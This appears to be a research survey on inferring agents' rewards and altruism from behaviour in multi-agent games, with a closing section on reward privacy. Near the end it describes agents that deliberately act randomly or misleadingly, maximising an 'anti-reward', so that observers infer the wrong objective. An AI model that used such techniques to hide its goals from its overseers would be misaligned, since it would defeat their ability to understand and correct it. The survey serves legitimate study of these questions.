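Suppose two chefs share a kitchen, both with β = 1, and the first passes its tomato to the second 73% of the time. Passing is then worth 1 more to the first chef than keeping the tomato. The first chef may like passing tomatoes, with an intrinsic reward of 1 and no altruism. Or it may get no reward of its own from passing, but weight the second chef's gain of 2 by λ = 0.5. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this pair.

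The two explanations make different predictions if the first chef works with a third, who has no use for tomatoes. A chef that likes passing tomatoes will still do so 73% of the time, but one that did it for its partner's sake no longer has a reason to prefer passing, so the figure will fall to 50%. To use this test, the observer must know what the partners want, which it also has to infer from their behaviour.

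### What a second group reveals

Villin and Dimitrakakis first show that observing one group is not enough to identify the agents' intrinsic rewards, even if the observer knows everyone's altruism level, because potential shaping still leaves many possible rewards. In single-agent problems, observing the agent in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. In a game, changing an agent's partners has much the same effect, because their policies help determine which state follows each of its actions.

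The main theorem covers n + 1 agents who play in groups of n. The observer must see each agent in two groups where its partners behave differently enough. Formally, this is a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the agent's transition probabilities in the two groups. If it holds, the only potential shaping that fits the agent's behaviour in both groups is adding a constant. When every agent meets this condition, the observer can determine all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

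An observer who is wrong about agent i's altruism, λᵢ, is also wrong about how much agent i values states in which the others do well. The observer could try to compensate by changing agent i's intrinsic reward, but this reward must be the same in both groups, and each group would need a different change. The observer could instead change the others' rewards, but those must also explain what the others do in their own two groups. The observer could also change agent i's expected returns, but the rank condition allows only constant changes to these.

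Observing enough groups takes at most one additional agent, and three groups can include every agent at least twice. If three chefs work in pairs, these groups are the three possible pairs.

The theorem's proof rules out the compensating changes one at a time, but gives no detailed argument for its claim that no combination of them would work. The theorem requires the partners' rewards to vary, because nobody can tell how much an agent cares about others whose rewards never change.

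The analysis is also limited by its assumption that all agents have the same, known rationality, without which their rewards have no common unit. In the kitchen, an observer can infer from the second chef's own choices only that its rationality times its gain from a tomato is 2. If its rationality is 1, it gains 2, and the first chef's altruism level is 0.5. If its rationality is 2, it gains only 1, and the same behaviour by the first chef implies an altruism level of 1. An observer that doesn't know which agents are more rational therefore can't measure their altruism exactly, however many groups it sees.

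The remaining constant doesn't affect an agent that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, provided that the agent can't change the length of an episode. But the constant can change who seems to have received more reward, so an inequity-averse agent would need some other way to determine the zero point of each agent's reward.

### The method in practice

Checking the rank condition on real data is difficult, and an observer often can't choose who works with whom. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each possible explanation and updates it with the observed behaviour. Their preferred method has two steps:

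1. For each group, it draws a sample of policies that could plausibly have produced the recorded behaviour.
2. It then searches for intrinsic rewards and altruism levels that make the sampled policies nearly stable in every group. Each agent has the same rewards and altruism level in all its groups, so an explanation that works for only one of them scores badly.

To measure stability, the method calculates how each agent would respond to the others' policies if it chose noisily under the proposed rewards. It compares this response with the agent's sampled policy, using the KL divergence, and adds up the differences over all states. The agent with the largest total determines the gap, and the probability of the proposed rewards is proportional to

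prior × exp(−c · gap)

where c sets how closely the observer expects the agents to follow their best noisy response. The gap is zero in a quantal response equilibrium, but the method also accepts behaviour that is only close to one. The observer doesn't need to know β either, because the method averages over a range of values.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested a direct method, which computes the full equilibrium for every proposed set of rewards and checks how well it predicts the recorded actions. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they report that the direct method took over 6,000 seconds on the main set of random games, compared with under 400 for the two-step method.

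### Two experiments with simulated agents

The first experiment used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. There were four agents, which made four possible groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each method 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four, and averaged the results over ten runs. They scaled the errors so that random guessing would have an expected error of 1.

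The two-step method's error in estimating altruism levels was 0.024 with data from four groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Its error in estimating intrinsic rewards was about seven times as high with one group as with four. Yu and colleagues' method, which Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to estimate altruism, had an altruism error of 3.313, which is worse than guessing. It had data from only one group, so the fair comparison is with the two-step method's 0.352.

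The additional groups may not explain the whole improvement, because the direct method's altruism error was already only 0.059 with one group, compared with 0.040 with four. The method may have done well with one group because the simulated agents behaved exactly as it assumes, and because the prior and the known range of rewards ruled out many of the explanations that the theory leaves open. It was less reliable in games with four players, where Villin and Dimitrakakis found inference extremely difficult with one group and much easier with five. But more groups are not always better, because adding groups without adding data leaves fewer recordings for each one.

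The second experiment tested whether an agent could use the inferred rewards to help another agent. It used a small kitchen based on Overcooked, with 3,420 states and three chefs who worked in pairs. The first chef earned a reward for delivering soup, the second for cooking and delivering, and the third for cooking. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The observer received 1,000 recordings, from either one pair or all three pairs.

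Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef in the first pair with an artificial agent. This agent maximised the replaced chef's inferred reward plus λ times the partner's inferred reward, with λ ranging from −8 to 8. The partner pursued only its own true reward. The last column of the table shows how far the partner's expected return was from what it would have been if the artificial agent had known the true rewards.

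| Method | Pairs observed | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in partner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step method | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With data from all three pairs, the artificial agent had almost the same effect on its partner, at every altruism level, as an agent with access to the true rewards would have had. It could therefore act altruistically even though it had observed only chefs that weren't altruistic. Copying a recorded chef gave the largest error in the partner's return, 0.548.

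When Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the intended altruism of an agent that used estimates from Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning, a recent inverse method, the agent's partner did no better and sometimes did worse. Acting on a wrong estimate can therefore harm the agent one is trying to help. The errors in the table suggest why. The method estimated the chefs' altruism about as well as the two-step method did with one pair, but it estimated their intrinsic rewards less accurately. Errors in the intrinsic rewards matter more because the partner's intrinsic reward determines what the artificial agent counts as helping, whereas the observed chefs' altruism levels aren't part of its objective. If the estimated reward is wrong, making the agent more altruistic makes it pursue the wrong goal more strongly.

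Both environments were small enough for the methods to store a separate value for every state and action. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the largest games they could handle without neural networks and left larger ones to future work. Their methods also require knowledge of how the environment responds to each combination of actions, and the observer sees the full state and everyone's actions for hundreds of thousands of steps. Agents with limited views in a game like Cleanup would observe much less. If another owner's agents could be recorded so thoroughly, inferring their rewards might itself breach privacy.

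The recorded agents were also unusually easy to interpret, because Villin and Dimitrakakis generated their behaviour from quantal response equilibria in which all agents were equally rational. In further tests, inference became difficult when the agents were either very random or almost perfectly rational. The estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses under a prior that made nearly all such rewards equally plausible.

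None of the recorded agents was still learning. In a group of learning agents, an agent that stops passing tomatoes may have found something better to do, even though its rewards and altruism haven't changed. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest learning from such agents as future work.

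## What errors in inferred rewards cost

An estimate of another agent's reward can fit everything the agent has done and still fail to predict what it will do next. The agent was responding to how others behaved at the time. Once the observer acts on its estimate, the observer's behaviour changes, and the other agent may respond in ways that don't appear in the record. The harm from an error therefore depends on how the observer uses the estimate.

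### Planning against an estimated follower

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, measure this cost in a game between a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a policy μ, which gives each of its actions a probability. The follower knows μ and responds according to the noisy-choice formula given earlier, with the value of each of its own actions averaged over the leader's. The leader estimates the follower's reward function, calculates which policy μ̂ would be best if the estimate were correct, and then uses μ̂ against the real follower. Its loss is

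max_μ J(μ) − J(μ̂)

where J(μ) is the leader's expected reward once the follower has responded to μ. The usual measure of regret holds the follower's behaviour fixed, so it doesn't count the effect of this response.

By this standard, even an incorrect estimate is good enough if the leader uses it to choose a policy about as good as the one it would have chosen with the true reward function. Bergerault and colleagues call this strategic identifiability. For example, an estimate that is wrong only by a constant doesn't make the leader's policy any worse.

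Other errors greatly reduce an agent's reward, and more data may not remove them. Suppose the leader chooses between a1 and a2 and the follower between b1 and b2. Follower F earns 2 for b1 if the leader plays a1 and 0 if it plays a2. For follower G, these two rewards are swapped. Both always earn 1 for b2. If the leader plays a1 and a2 equally often, either follower earns 1 on average for b1, the same as for b2, so both choose b1 half the time. The leader then can't learn which follower it faces, however many rounds it watches.

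The difference appears when the leader changes its policy. With rationality β = 1, the followers choose b1 with these probabilities:

| Leader's policy | Follower F | Follower G |
|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 73% | 27% |
| Equal mix | 50% | 50% |
| Always a2 | 27% | 73% |

Suppose the leader earns 1 when the follower plays b1 and nothing otherwise. It should always play a1 against F and a2 against G. If it mistakes G for F, it earns 0.27 instead of 0.73, a loss of 0.46. If it keeps mixing a1 and a2, it loses 0.23 against either follower. The loss from a mistake is larger against a more rational follower, and at β = 5 a leader that confuses the two loses almost the whole reward of 1.

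Bergerault and colleagues prove a general version. For any fixed policy the leader might use while observing, they construct two followers that respond identically to it but require different plans from the leader. At β = 1, in a game where the leader's reward lies between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a loss below about 0.08 with probability greater than one half, however many rounds it observes.

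The theorem doesn't rule out inferring rewards by watching a fixed policy. A follower with n actions provides n − 1 equations, which may be enough if the reward function has few unknown parts. The example has one equation for four unknown rewards.

### Choosing informative interactions

The leader can solve the problem in the example by playing only a1 for a while. If the follower then chooses b1 in seven of ten rounds, that record is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely with F as with G.

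Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm looks for such tests automatically. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how well a patrol covers a location, and that only the weights are unknown. After a warm-up with a varied set of policies, it repeats three steps:

1. It finds the weights that make the follower's choices so far most likely.
2. It selects the leader policy that should reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain.
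3. It uses that policy for one round and records the follower's response.

The second step relies on Fisher information, which measures how strongly the follower's choice probabilities depend on the weights. The example can be reduced to a single weight ω, with b1 worth ω more than b2 after a1 and ω less after a2. If the leader plays a1 with probability q and the follower then chooses b1 with probability p, one round provides the information

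β²(2q − 1)² · p(1 − p)

Playing an equal mix of actions provides no information. If the leader starts from the estimate ω = 0, playing only a1 provides four times as much information as playing a1 75% of the time.

After K rounds, the loss is at most proportional to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the hardest games. Their upper bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, while the lower bound grows only with the square root of that number.

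The guarantee also requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the follower's rationality and the size of its weights, because a highly rational follower rarely takes its worse actions.

### The anti-poaching experiment

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The simulation comes from the GUARD benchmark and uses recorded elephant movements. The map is a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible locations. The rangers choose probabilities for 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and the poacher responds by choosing a location. The poacher's reward has three features: how much of the location the patrol covers, how valuable the location is for poaching, and the product of the two. The true weights are 0, 1 and −2/3, so full coverage reduces a location's value to the poacher by two thirds. The algorithm is given the poacher's rationality,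 which is about 2.165.

The rangers' main objective was to minimise the poacher's reward. Bergerault and colleagues also tested whether the estimated reward was useful for other purposes, such as protecting particular areas. They generated 500 random sets of priorities and selected the ten most varied. The rangers then had to plan for each set without observing the poacher again.

The comparison included methods that choose patrol policies at random and methods that watch a fixed expert who already plays an equilibrium. Over 50 random seeds, the active algorithm did about as well as or better than the best alternatives. Its advantage over the strongest method that watches an expert was small on the main objective but clear on the ten new objectives. The expert's patrols already suited the main objective, so watching them showed how the poacher responds to the patrols that matter for it. The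 other objectives require patrols that the expert seldom used.

This experiment doesn't test the impossibility result. With 23 locations, even a fixed patrol policy provides 22 equations for three unknown weights, which would normally be enough. The experiment shows that choosing interactions can make learning more efficient, not that it is necessary here. The theory also doesn't explain why the algorithm did well. The experiment used a warm-up of 50 rounds or none, while the formula behind the guarantee gives a warm-up of roughly 100,000 rounds for this game, even without its constants and logarithmic terms.

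A smaller test shows more clearly when random exploration fails. The leader has many actions, but only one affects the follower's reward. That action gives the leader an expected reward of 0.88, and all the others give a safe 0.75. If the leader underestimates the follower's weight by about half, it chooses a safe action and loses 0.13 in expected reward. The active algorithm quickly concentrated on the informative action, while random policies spent more of their rounds on uninformative ones as the number of actions grew.

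All these experiments measure loss only for the final plan, so they leave out what the leader gives up while probing. Ignoring that loss is reasonable in a simulated park, but an agent in Harvest that takes the last apple in a patch to see how others react destroys the patch. The method also works only for games in which each player acts once per round. Bergerault and colleagues leave games with changing states to future work.

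### When the observer misjudges rationality

The active algorithm needs the value of β, but a wrong value may do little harm to the leader's predictions, because the follower's choices depend only on the product of β and its rewards.

The same mistake can lower the total reward if the observer is designed to help. Suppose it maximises the sum of both agents' rewards, assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1, and can give up 1 unit of its own reward to increase the follower's by 1.5. It will estimate the follower's gain at only 0.75 and not help, although helping would have increased the true sum.

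Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the error can be much worse if the observer knows nothing about the other agent's rationality. They describe an agent as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

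An agent that eats every apple it can reach may like apples and plan well, or it may hate apples and consistently choose the action that is worst for it. In a single noisy choice, the second explanation changes the signs of both β and the rewards, which leaves every probability the same. Observing the agent in more environments can resolve some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because both explanations predict the same behavior in every environment.

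A leader that only wants to predict the agent therefore loses nothing by choosing the wrong explanation, but a benevolent agent that chose it would take the apples away.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't avoid absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program. Some useless explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, combined with a reward of zero for everything. The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

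If the observer can't rule out any reward function, it can't find a safe way to help. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions it can't derive from behaviour. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Other researchers have built in assumptions about specific biases. Evans and colleagues, for instance, infer a person's preferences together with a tendency to plan only a short way ahead or to overvalue immediate rewards. This approach narrows the possible explanations but doesn't refute the theorem, and it works only if the list of biases includes the right one.

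Noisy choice is itself an assumption of this kind, and it fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a driver takes the slower of two roads on 20 consecutive days because she doesn't know about the faster one. If the faster road were worth 1 more to her and β were 1, the formula would give 20 slow choices in a row a probability of about four in a trillion, so the observer would conclude that she prefers the slow road.

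The assumption that behaviour roughly maximises reward is better justified for artificial agents, because developers usually train them to maximise reward. But trained agents can also fail to do so in systematic ways. An independent learner in Cleanup may never clean because it has not discovered that cleaning produces apples, and an observer that assumes it plans competently will infer the wrong reward.

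### Agents that are still learning

Changes in an agent's behaviour can be more informative than the behaviour itself. Suppose an agent cleans 10% of the times it can. If the observer assumes that the agent has finished learning and that β is 1, it will conclude that cleaning is worth ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, less to the agent than the alternative. But if the agent used to clean only 5% of the time, it may be learning that cleaning is worth more.

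Jacq and colleagues introduced this problem under the name Learning from a Learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer that receives the parameters of the learner's policy at several stages, along with recordings of its behaviour at each stage. It looks for a reward function that would explain each update. For a learner that follows the gradient of its expected return J, the update is

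θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α∇J(θₜ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and α is the learning rate. In a one-step choice between cleaning and not cleaning, let θ be the logarithm of the odds of cleaning. The gradient is then p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, where p is the probability of cleaning. If p is 0.1, α is 0.1 and θ rises by 0.009, cleaning must be worth 1 more than the alternative. If the observer doesn't know α, it again learns only a product: a large reward and slow learning look the same as a small reward and fast learning.

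*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the states the agent visits and the actions it takes while learning, without its policy parameters, so the observer must reconstruct the changing policy from the agent's behaviour. The method assumes that the agent updates its policy by gradient steps with a known and sufficiently small learning rate.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can guarantee under weaker assumptions. They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall compared with the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. To find out what such a learner should do, the observer can simply predict that the learner's most recent action is the best one or, with several states, that its most recent action in each state is the best one there. The cumulative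 loss from following these predictions exceeds the learner's regret by at most 1 or, with several states, by at most the number of states.

However, no method can guarantee that the observer will recover the size of the rewards, because for every method there is a no-regret learner for which the average error never falls to zero. A learner that has settled on action A might earn 1 for A and 0.9 for B, or 1 for A and 0 for B, and its behavior from then on could be the same in both cases. This is a serious limitation for an observer that wants to know how much another agent would lose by making a sacrifice.

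The result is better when the learner keeps choosing noisily and its own reward estimates gradually become accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can then apply the noisy-choice formula to how often the learner has chosen each action so far, and the average error will shrink. The observer must know β and the sum of the rewards for all the actions.

A learner's early mistakes can affect such an estimate for a long time. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B and β is 1, but the learner chooses at random for 100 steps and then chooses A 73% of the time. The difference estimated from typical choice frequencies would be only 0.47 after 200 steps and 0.89 after 1,000.

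These guarantees apply to one learner in an environment with fixed rules. In a group of learning agents, the best action can also change while the observer collects data, because the other agents change their policies.

### Inferring drivers' preferences

These ideas have long been applied to driving, because an autonomous car has to predict how human drivers will respond to it. In 2019, Schwarting and colleagues added social value orientation to a game-theoretic approach to this problem. They used it both to control an autonomous vehicle and to estimate the intentions of human drivers, according to *RACE-SM* (2024), which applies the same concept to cars joining a motorway.

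*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) uses a similar model. Each driver maximises a weighted sum of a personal reward and the average reward of the adjacent vehicles, and the driver's social value orientation determines the weights. The personal reward is itself a weighted combination of three objectives. The model can therefore represent a driver who slows down to let another car merge, which a model of purely selfish drivers may fail to predict.

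But a driver who slows down may be altruistic or may care only about avoiding a collision, and the two kinds of driver may respond differently if the merging car hesitates. The car usually has only a few seconds of behaviour to tell them apart, far less than in the recordings that Villin and Dimitrakakis used to separate altruism from intrinsic rewards.

Small errors can matter because the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose merging saves a car 5 seconds if the other driver yields. If the other driver doesn't yield, merging causes emergency braking, which the car's designers consider as bad as a 100-second delay. The car should merge only if the probability of yielding is above about 95%. If it estimates 97% and the true figure is 90%, it will merge and lose the equivalent of 5.5 seconds on average.

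*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats human drivers' social value orientation as unknown and their altruism as unsafe to rely on. The autonomous vehicles have a social value orientation of their own and learn to influence human drivers in ways that benefit the group. The vehicles therefore don't need to estimate each driver's orientation, but they still have to learn how people respond to them.

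### Copying behaviour instead

An observer could also copy the behavior it sees instead of inferring rewards. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study this option for a mediator that recommends actions to a group, such as a navigation app that gives each driver a route. The mediator doesn't know the drivers' rewards, but it has a record of an expert mediator's recommendations.

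If every driver always obeys, a mediator that copies the expert's recommendations in the situations that actually occur will serve each driver about as well as the expert did. But drivers who pursue their own interests may deviate, so Tang, Fang and colleagues also measure the most that any driver could gain by disobeying. The regret gap is the difference between this maximum gain under the learned mediator and under the expert.

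They prove that a perfect copy can still have a large regret gap. Suppose the expert sends everyone along the main road and would reroute the others if a driver turned off, so that turning off never benefits that driver. Nobody turns off, so the record doesn't show the rerouting. A mediator trained on the record makes the same recommendations as the expert while everyone obeys, but after a deviation it may recommend routes that leave the side road empty. If the driver who turned off then gains 1 at each of the next 100 steps, the regret gap is about 100. In the worst case, the gap grows in proportion to the length of the game, and recording more obedient drivers doesn't reduce it.

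Inverse reinforcement learning can have the same problem. Tang, Fang and colleagues analyse a version that searches for behaviour that can't be distinguished from the expert's record under any reward function. This version also matches the expert only in states the expert visited. Letting the learner practise in the environment doesn't help, because the environment doesn't show what the expert would have recommended.

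Two algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, obtain the missing information in different ways. MALICE requires a record in which the expert visits every possible state, and gives more weight to states that a deviating agent would reach. If the expert spends as little as 1% of its time in some states, the guarantee for ordinary copying is about 100 times weaker than the one for MALICE. BLADES simulates the deviations and asks the expert what it would recommend after each one. Both are theoretical and have to consider every possible deviation by every agent. The researchers leave practical versions to future work.

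Later research has described more precisely which states the record has to cover. Bergerault and colleagues object that some newer methods collect this information by controlling all the agents in turn, which is unrealistic when the agents belong to rivals. In their method, the leader controls only itself and learns from how the follower reacts.

A copied policy is also tied to the objective it was copied from. If the rangers decide to protect a different part of the park, a copy of the old patrols is of little use, but they can use an estimate of the poacher's reward to plan new ones. That estimate is reliable only where earlier patrols revealed how the poacher's choices depend on coverage. In both cases, therefore, the rangers need evidence from situations that ordinary behaviour may never produce.

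## What behaviour reveals about private objectives, and what hiding them costs

An agent that doesn't report its rewards still reveals information about them through its actions, and anyone who watches for long enough can estimate them by inverse reinforcement learning. This helps observers that want to cooperate with the agent as well as those that want to exploit it. The agent can try to hide its rewards, but it usually has to give up some of its return to do so.

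### Who gains from knowing a reward

Suppose a product costs a seller 1 to make. Half the buyers value it at 10 and half at 6, and the seller can't tell them apart. At a price of 6, everyone buys and the seller earns 5 per buyer. At a price of 10, only half of them buy and the seller earns an average of 4.5 per buyer. The seller therefore charges 6, and a buyer who values the product at 10 gains 4. If the seller learns this buyer's valuation, it can raise the price to just under 10 and take almost all of that gain.

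A cooperative partner can use the same knowledge to create value. Suppose the partner has one free unit to give either to this buyer, who values it at 10, or to someone who values it at 6. If the partner tosses a coin, the unit is worth 8 on average to whoever receives it. A partner that knows both valuations gives the unit to this buyer instead.

An agent's behaviour usually doesn't reveal the scale of its rewards. But prices provide a scale, so a buyer who pays 9 for a product shows that it is worth at least 9 to them.

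A buyer who knows this may hide a high valuation. Suppose the seller tries a price of 8 and treats a refusal as a sign of a low valuation. A buyer who values the product at 10 gains 2 by accepting, but then faces a price of almost 10 on every later purchase. Refusing gives up the 2 but lowers the later price to 6, so the buyer gains 4 on each later purchase. Refusing for this reason works less well against a seller who expects it.

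Similar conflicts arise without prices. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, infer rewards from simulated combat, where one side could identify an overly aggressive opponent and set a trap for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an adversary that estimates a radar's objective, predicts its behaviour and jams it. Bergerault and colleagues had rangers infer a poacher's reward, but poachers can also watch the patrols to work out where the animals are.

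### What differential privacy promises

The standard protection for sensitive data is differential privacy, which adds randomness to a computation so that its output reveals little about any small part of its input. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent inputs d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Adjacent inputs differ by no more than a chosen amount, such as one person's record or a small change in one reward. A smaller privacy budget ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small probability of a larger leak.

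Suppose δ is 0 and an observer initially considers two adjacent inputs equally likely. After seeing the output, the observer can be at most 52% confident in either input if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the observer can be more than 99.99% confident, so the guarantee gives very little protection.

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested whether private training also hides rewards. They used 24 maps of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a frozen grid to a goal without falling into holes. They trained some agents without noise and others with eight private methods, which add noise to the value updates, the networks' gradients or the value function, at privacy budgets from 0.1 to 10. An attacker who knew the rules of the environment and the finished policy then used a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct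 the rewards.

The error in the reconstructed rewards did not depend on the privacy budget. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making the policy private doesn't keep the reward private. In some of the maps they show, the attacker located obstacles and rewarding areas, although in one it also mistook a dead end for a valuable place.

However, an error that stays constant across privacy budgets doesn't show how much leaked, because an attack that recovers very little at every budget would produce the same pattern. At ε = 0.1, the noise had a standard deviation of about 2,080 in the value updates and over 94,000 in the gradients, although the privacy calculation assumes that a change in the rewards shifts these quantities by at most about 1. A policy trained with so much noise should contain almost no information about the rewards. If the attack does as well on that policy as on one trained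 without noise, its results may depend little on the policy. Prakash and colleagues compare the attack's results on private and ordinary policies, but don't compare them with a guess that ignores the policy.

### Why private training can still leave the reward visible

A better reason to doubt that private training hides rewards is that the privacy guarantee may cover something other than an agent's reward function. In *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026), each episode involves a different user, and the guarantee limits how much the output depends on any one user's record. The method then publishes the final policy. The guarantee can protect a single user among thousands, but if one agent has the same reward function in every episode, hiding any single episode does little to hide that function.

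Even when the guarantee covers the reward function, it makes only similar functions hard to distinguish. Suppose adjacent reward functions differ by at most 1, and an observer wants to know whether a place is worth 100 or −100 to an agent. Those two functions are 200 steps between adjacent functions apart, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the observed policy could be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely under one as under the other.

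Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) make a related objection in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*. An observer usually needs to know which outcomes the agent prefers rather than its exact reward function, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour anyway. Two functions that are numerically close can still imply different preferences. Any policy that does well must also reflect the agent's preferences to some extent.

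Training can leak information as well. Mohamed and colleagues' agents exchange observations and actions while they learn, which gives every agent the kind of record that inverse reinforcement learning requires. Exchanging gradients instead may not prevent this. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an attack that uses an agent's training gradients to reconstruct what the agent saw and did. The attack recovered the actions almost perfectly and the images roughly, with a typical error of about 11% of the full brightness range. Simple defences, such as removing some gradient values or storing them less precisely, left substantial leakage.

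### Adding noise to the reward before planning

An agent can also add the noise to its reward function and then plan with the noisy version. Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output is also private, provided that the computation doesn't use the original data again. The policy, and anything an observer infers from watching it, therefore has the same privacy guarantee as the noisy rewards.

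Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this to a team whose members send their reward functions to a central planner. They write agent i's rewards for all states and actions as one long list Rᵢ. The agent sends

R̃ᵢ = Rᵢ + wᵢ

where each entry of wᵢ is random noise from a normal distribution. Here two reward functions are adjacent if they differ in only one entry, by at most a chosen amount. The planner then finds the joint policy that maximises the average of the noisy rewards.

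The alternative is to let the planner collect the true rewards and add noise to their average. This does much worse here, although it usually gives better results in other applications of differential privacy. Each of an agent's rewards appears in the joint reward function once for every combination of the other agents' actions, so changing one reward changes many entries, and the planner has to add more noise to hide the change. With ε = 1, agents that add their own noise need a standard deviation of about 2.5 for any team size, while a planner would need 129 for five agents and over 66,000 for ten. Agents that add their own noise also don't have to trust the planner with their true rewards.

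Benvenuti and colleagues measured how much return agents lose when they hide their rewards with noise, using a 4 × 4 grid where two agents had to meet in one corner. Staying there together earned each agent 5 per step, and everything else earned −1. With ε = 1.3, planning with noisy rewards reduced the return by about 5% on average. With ε = 0.1, it reduced the return by 108%, making it negative. When the reward for meeting was 50 instead of 5, the loss at ε = 0.1 was only 1.5%.

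The difference comes from the size of the noise relative to the gap between rewards. The probabilities that Benvenuti and colleagues report imply noise with a standard deviation of about 13 at ε = 0.1. This is more than twice the gap of 6 between the goal's reward and all others in the version with a goal reward of 5, but much less than the gap of 51 in the other version. With the larger gap, the planner still sends the agents to the right corner.

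For the same reason, an observer can still see where the agents are going. In both versions ε is 0.1, but the formal guarantee covers only small differences between reward functions, and an agent that keeps walking to the same corner and staying there has revealed its goal. Privacy did little harm to performance in this case because it left the most important fact, the agents' goals, visible. Benvenuti and colleagues give guidelines for choosing rewards so that these goals survive the noise. This is useful only if the exact reward values are sensitive and the goals are not.

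In another simulation, they hid a vehicle's destination by sending it through waypoints chosen with noisy rewards. Without this protection, an adversary that extrapolated the vehicle's motion could identify the destination when the vehicle was still 101.5 km away. With ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the adversary succeeded. The method only needed to delay discovery, because the vehicle reveals its destination on arrival.

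### Random behaviour and misleading behaviour

An agent can also hide its objective by choosing behaviour that is hard to interpret, instead of adding noise to its rewards. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), an agent deliberately chooses slightly worse actions to spoil an adversary's estimate of its objective. The method relies on Afriat's theorem from economics, which gives inequalities that a set of choices must satisfy if whoever makes them is maximising some utility function. In the paper's radar example, the agent picks responses that only just satisfy these inequalities under its true objective, so that objective no longer stands out as a good explanation of its behaviour.

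Chirra and colleagues prove that a simpler method, acting as randomly as possible while keeping the average return above some minimum, does not hide the reward function from an observer that knows the agent's policy exactly. The most random policy with a given return follows the noisy-choice formula with a lower rationality. The observer can therefore recover a reward function that ranks all policies as the true one does, unless the minimum is so low that the agent can act completely at random.

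The agent can instead mislead the observer by maximising an "anti-reward", which is high for behaviour that its best policy would avoid, while keeping its true return above the minimum. One version sets the anti-reward for action a in state s to −ln π*(a | s), where π* is the best policy made slightly random, so actions that π* rarely takes score highly.

Suppose an agent can visit places worth 1, 2 and 3 and must get an average of 2.5. The table shows the most random policy that achieves this and a misleading one.

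| Policy | Visits to the place worth 1 | Visits to the place worth 2 | Visits to the place worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most random | 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% |
| Misleading | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Under the first policy, each place gets about 2.3 times as many visits as the next-best one, so an observer that assumes noisy choice will infer the correct ranking and the equal spacing. Under the second, the same observer will conclude that the worst place is better than the middle one. Although only the second policy hides the ranking, both yield 0.5 less reward than always visiting the best place.

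Chirra and colleagues tested both approaches against an observer with exact knowledge of the agent's policy. The next table gives the average correlation between inferred and true rewards, so lower values mean more privacy. The misleading agents used the anti-reward described above.

| Environment | Random behaviour | Misleading behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
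| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
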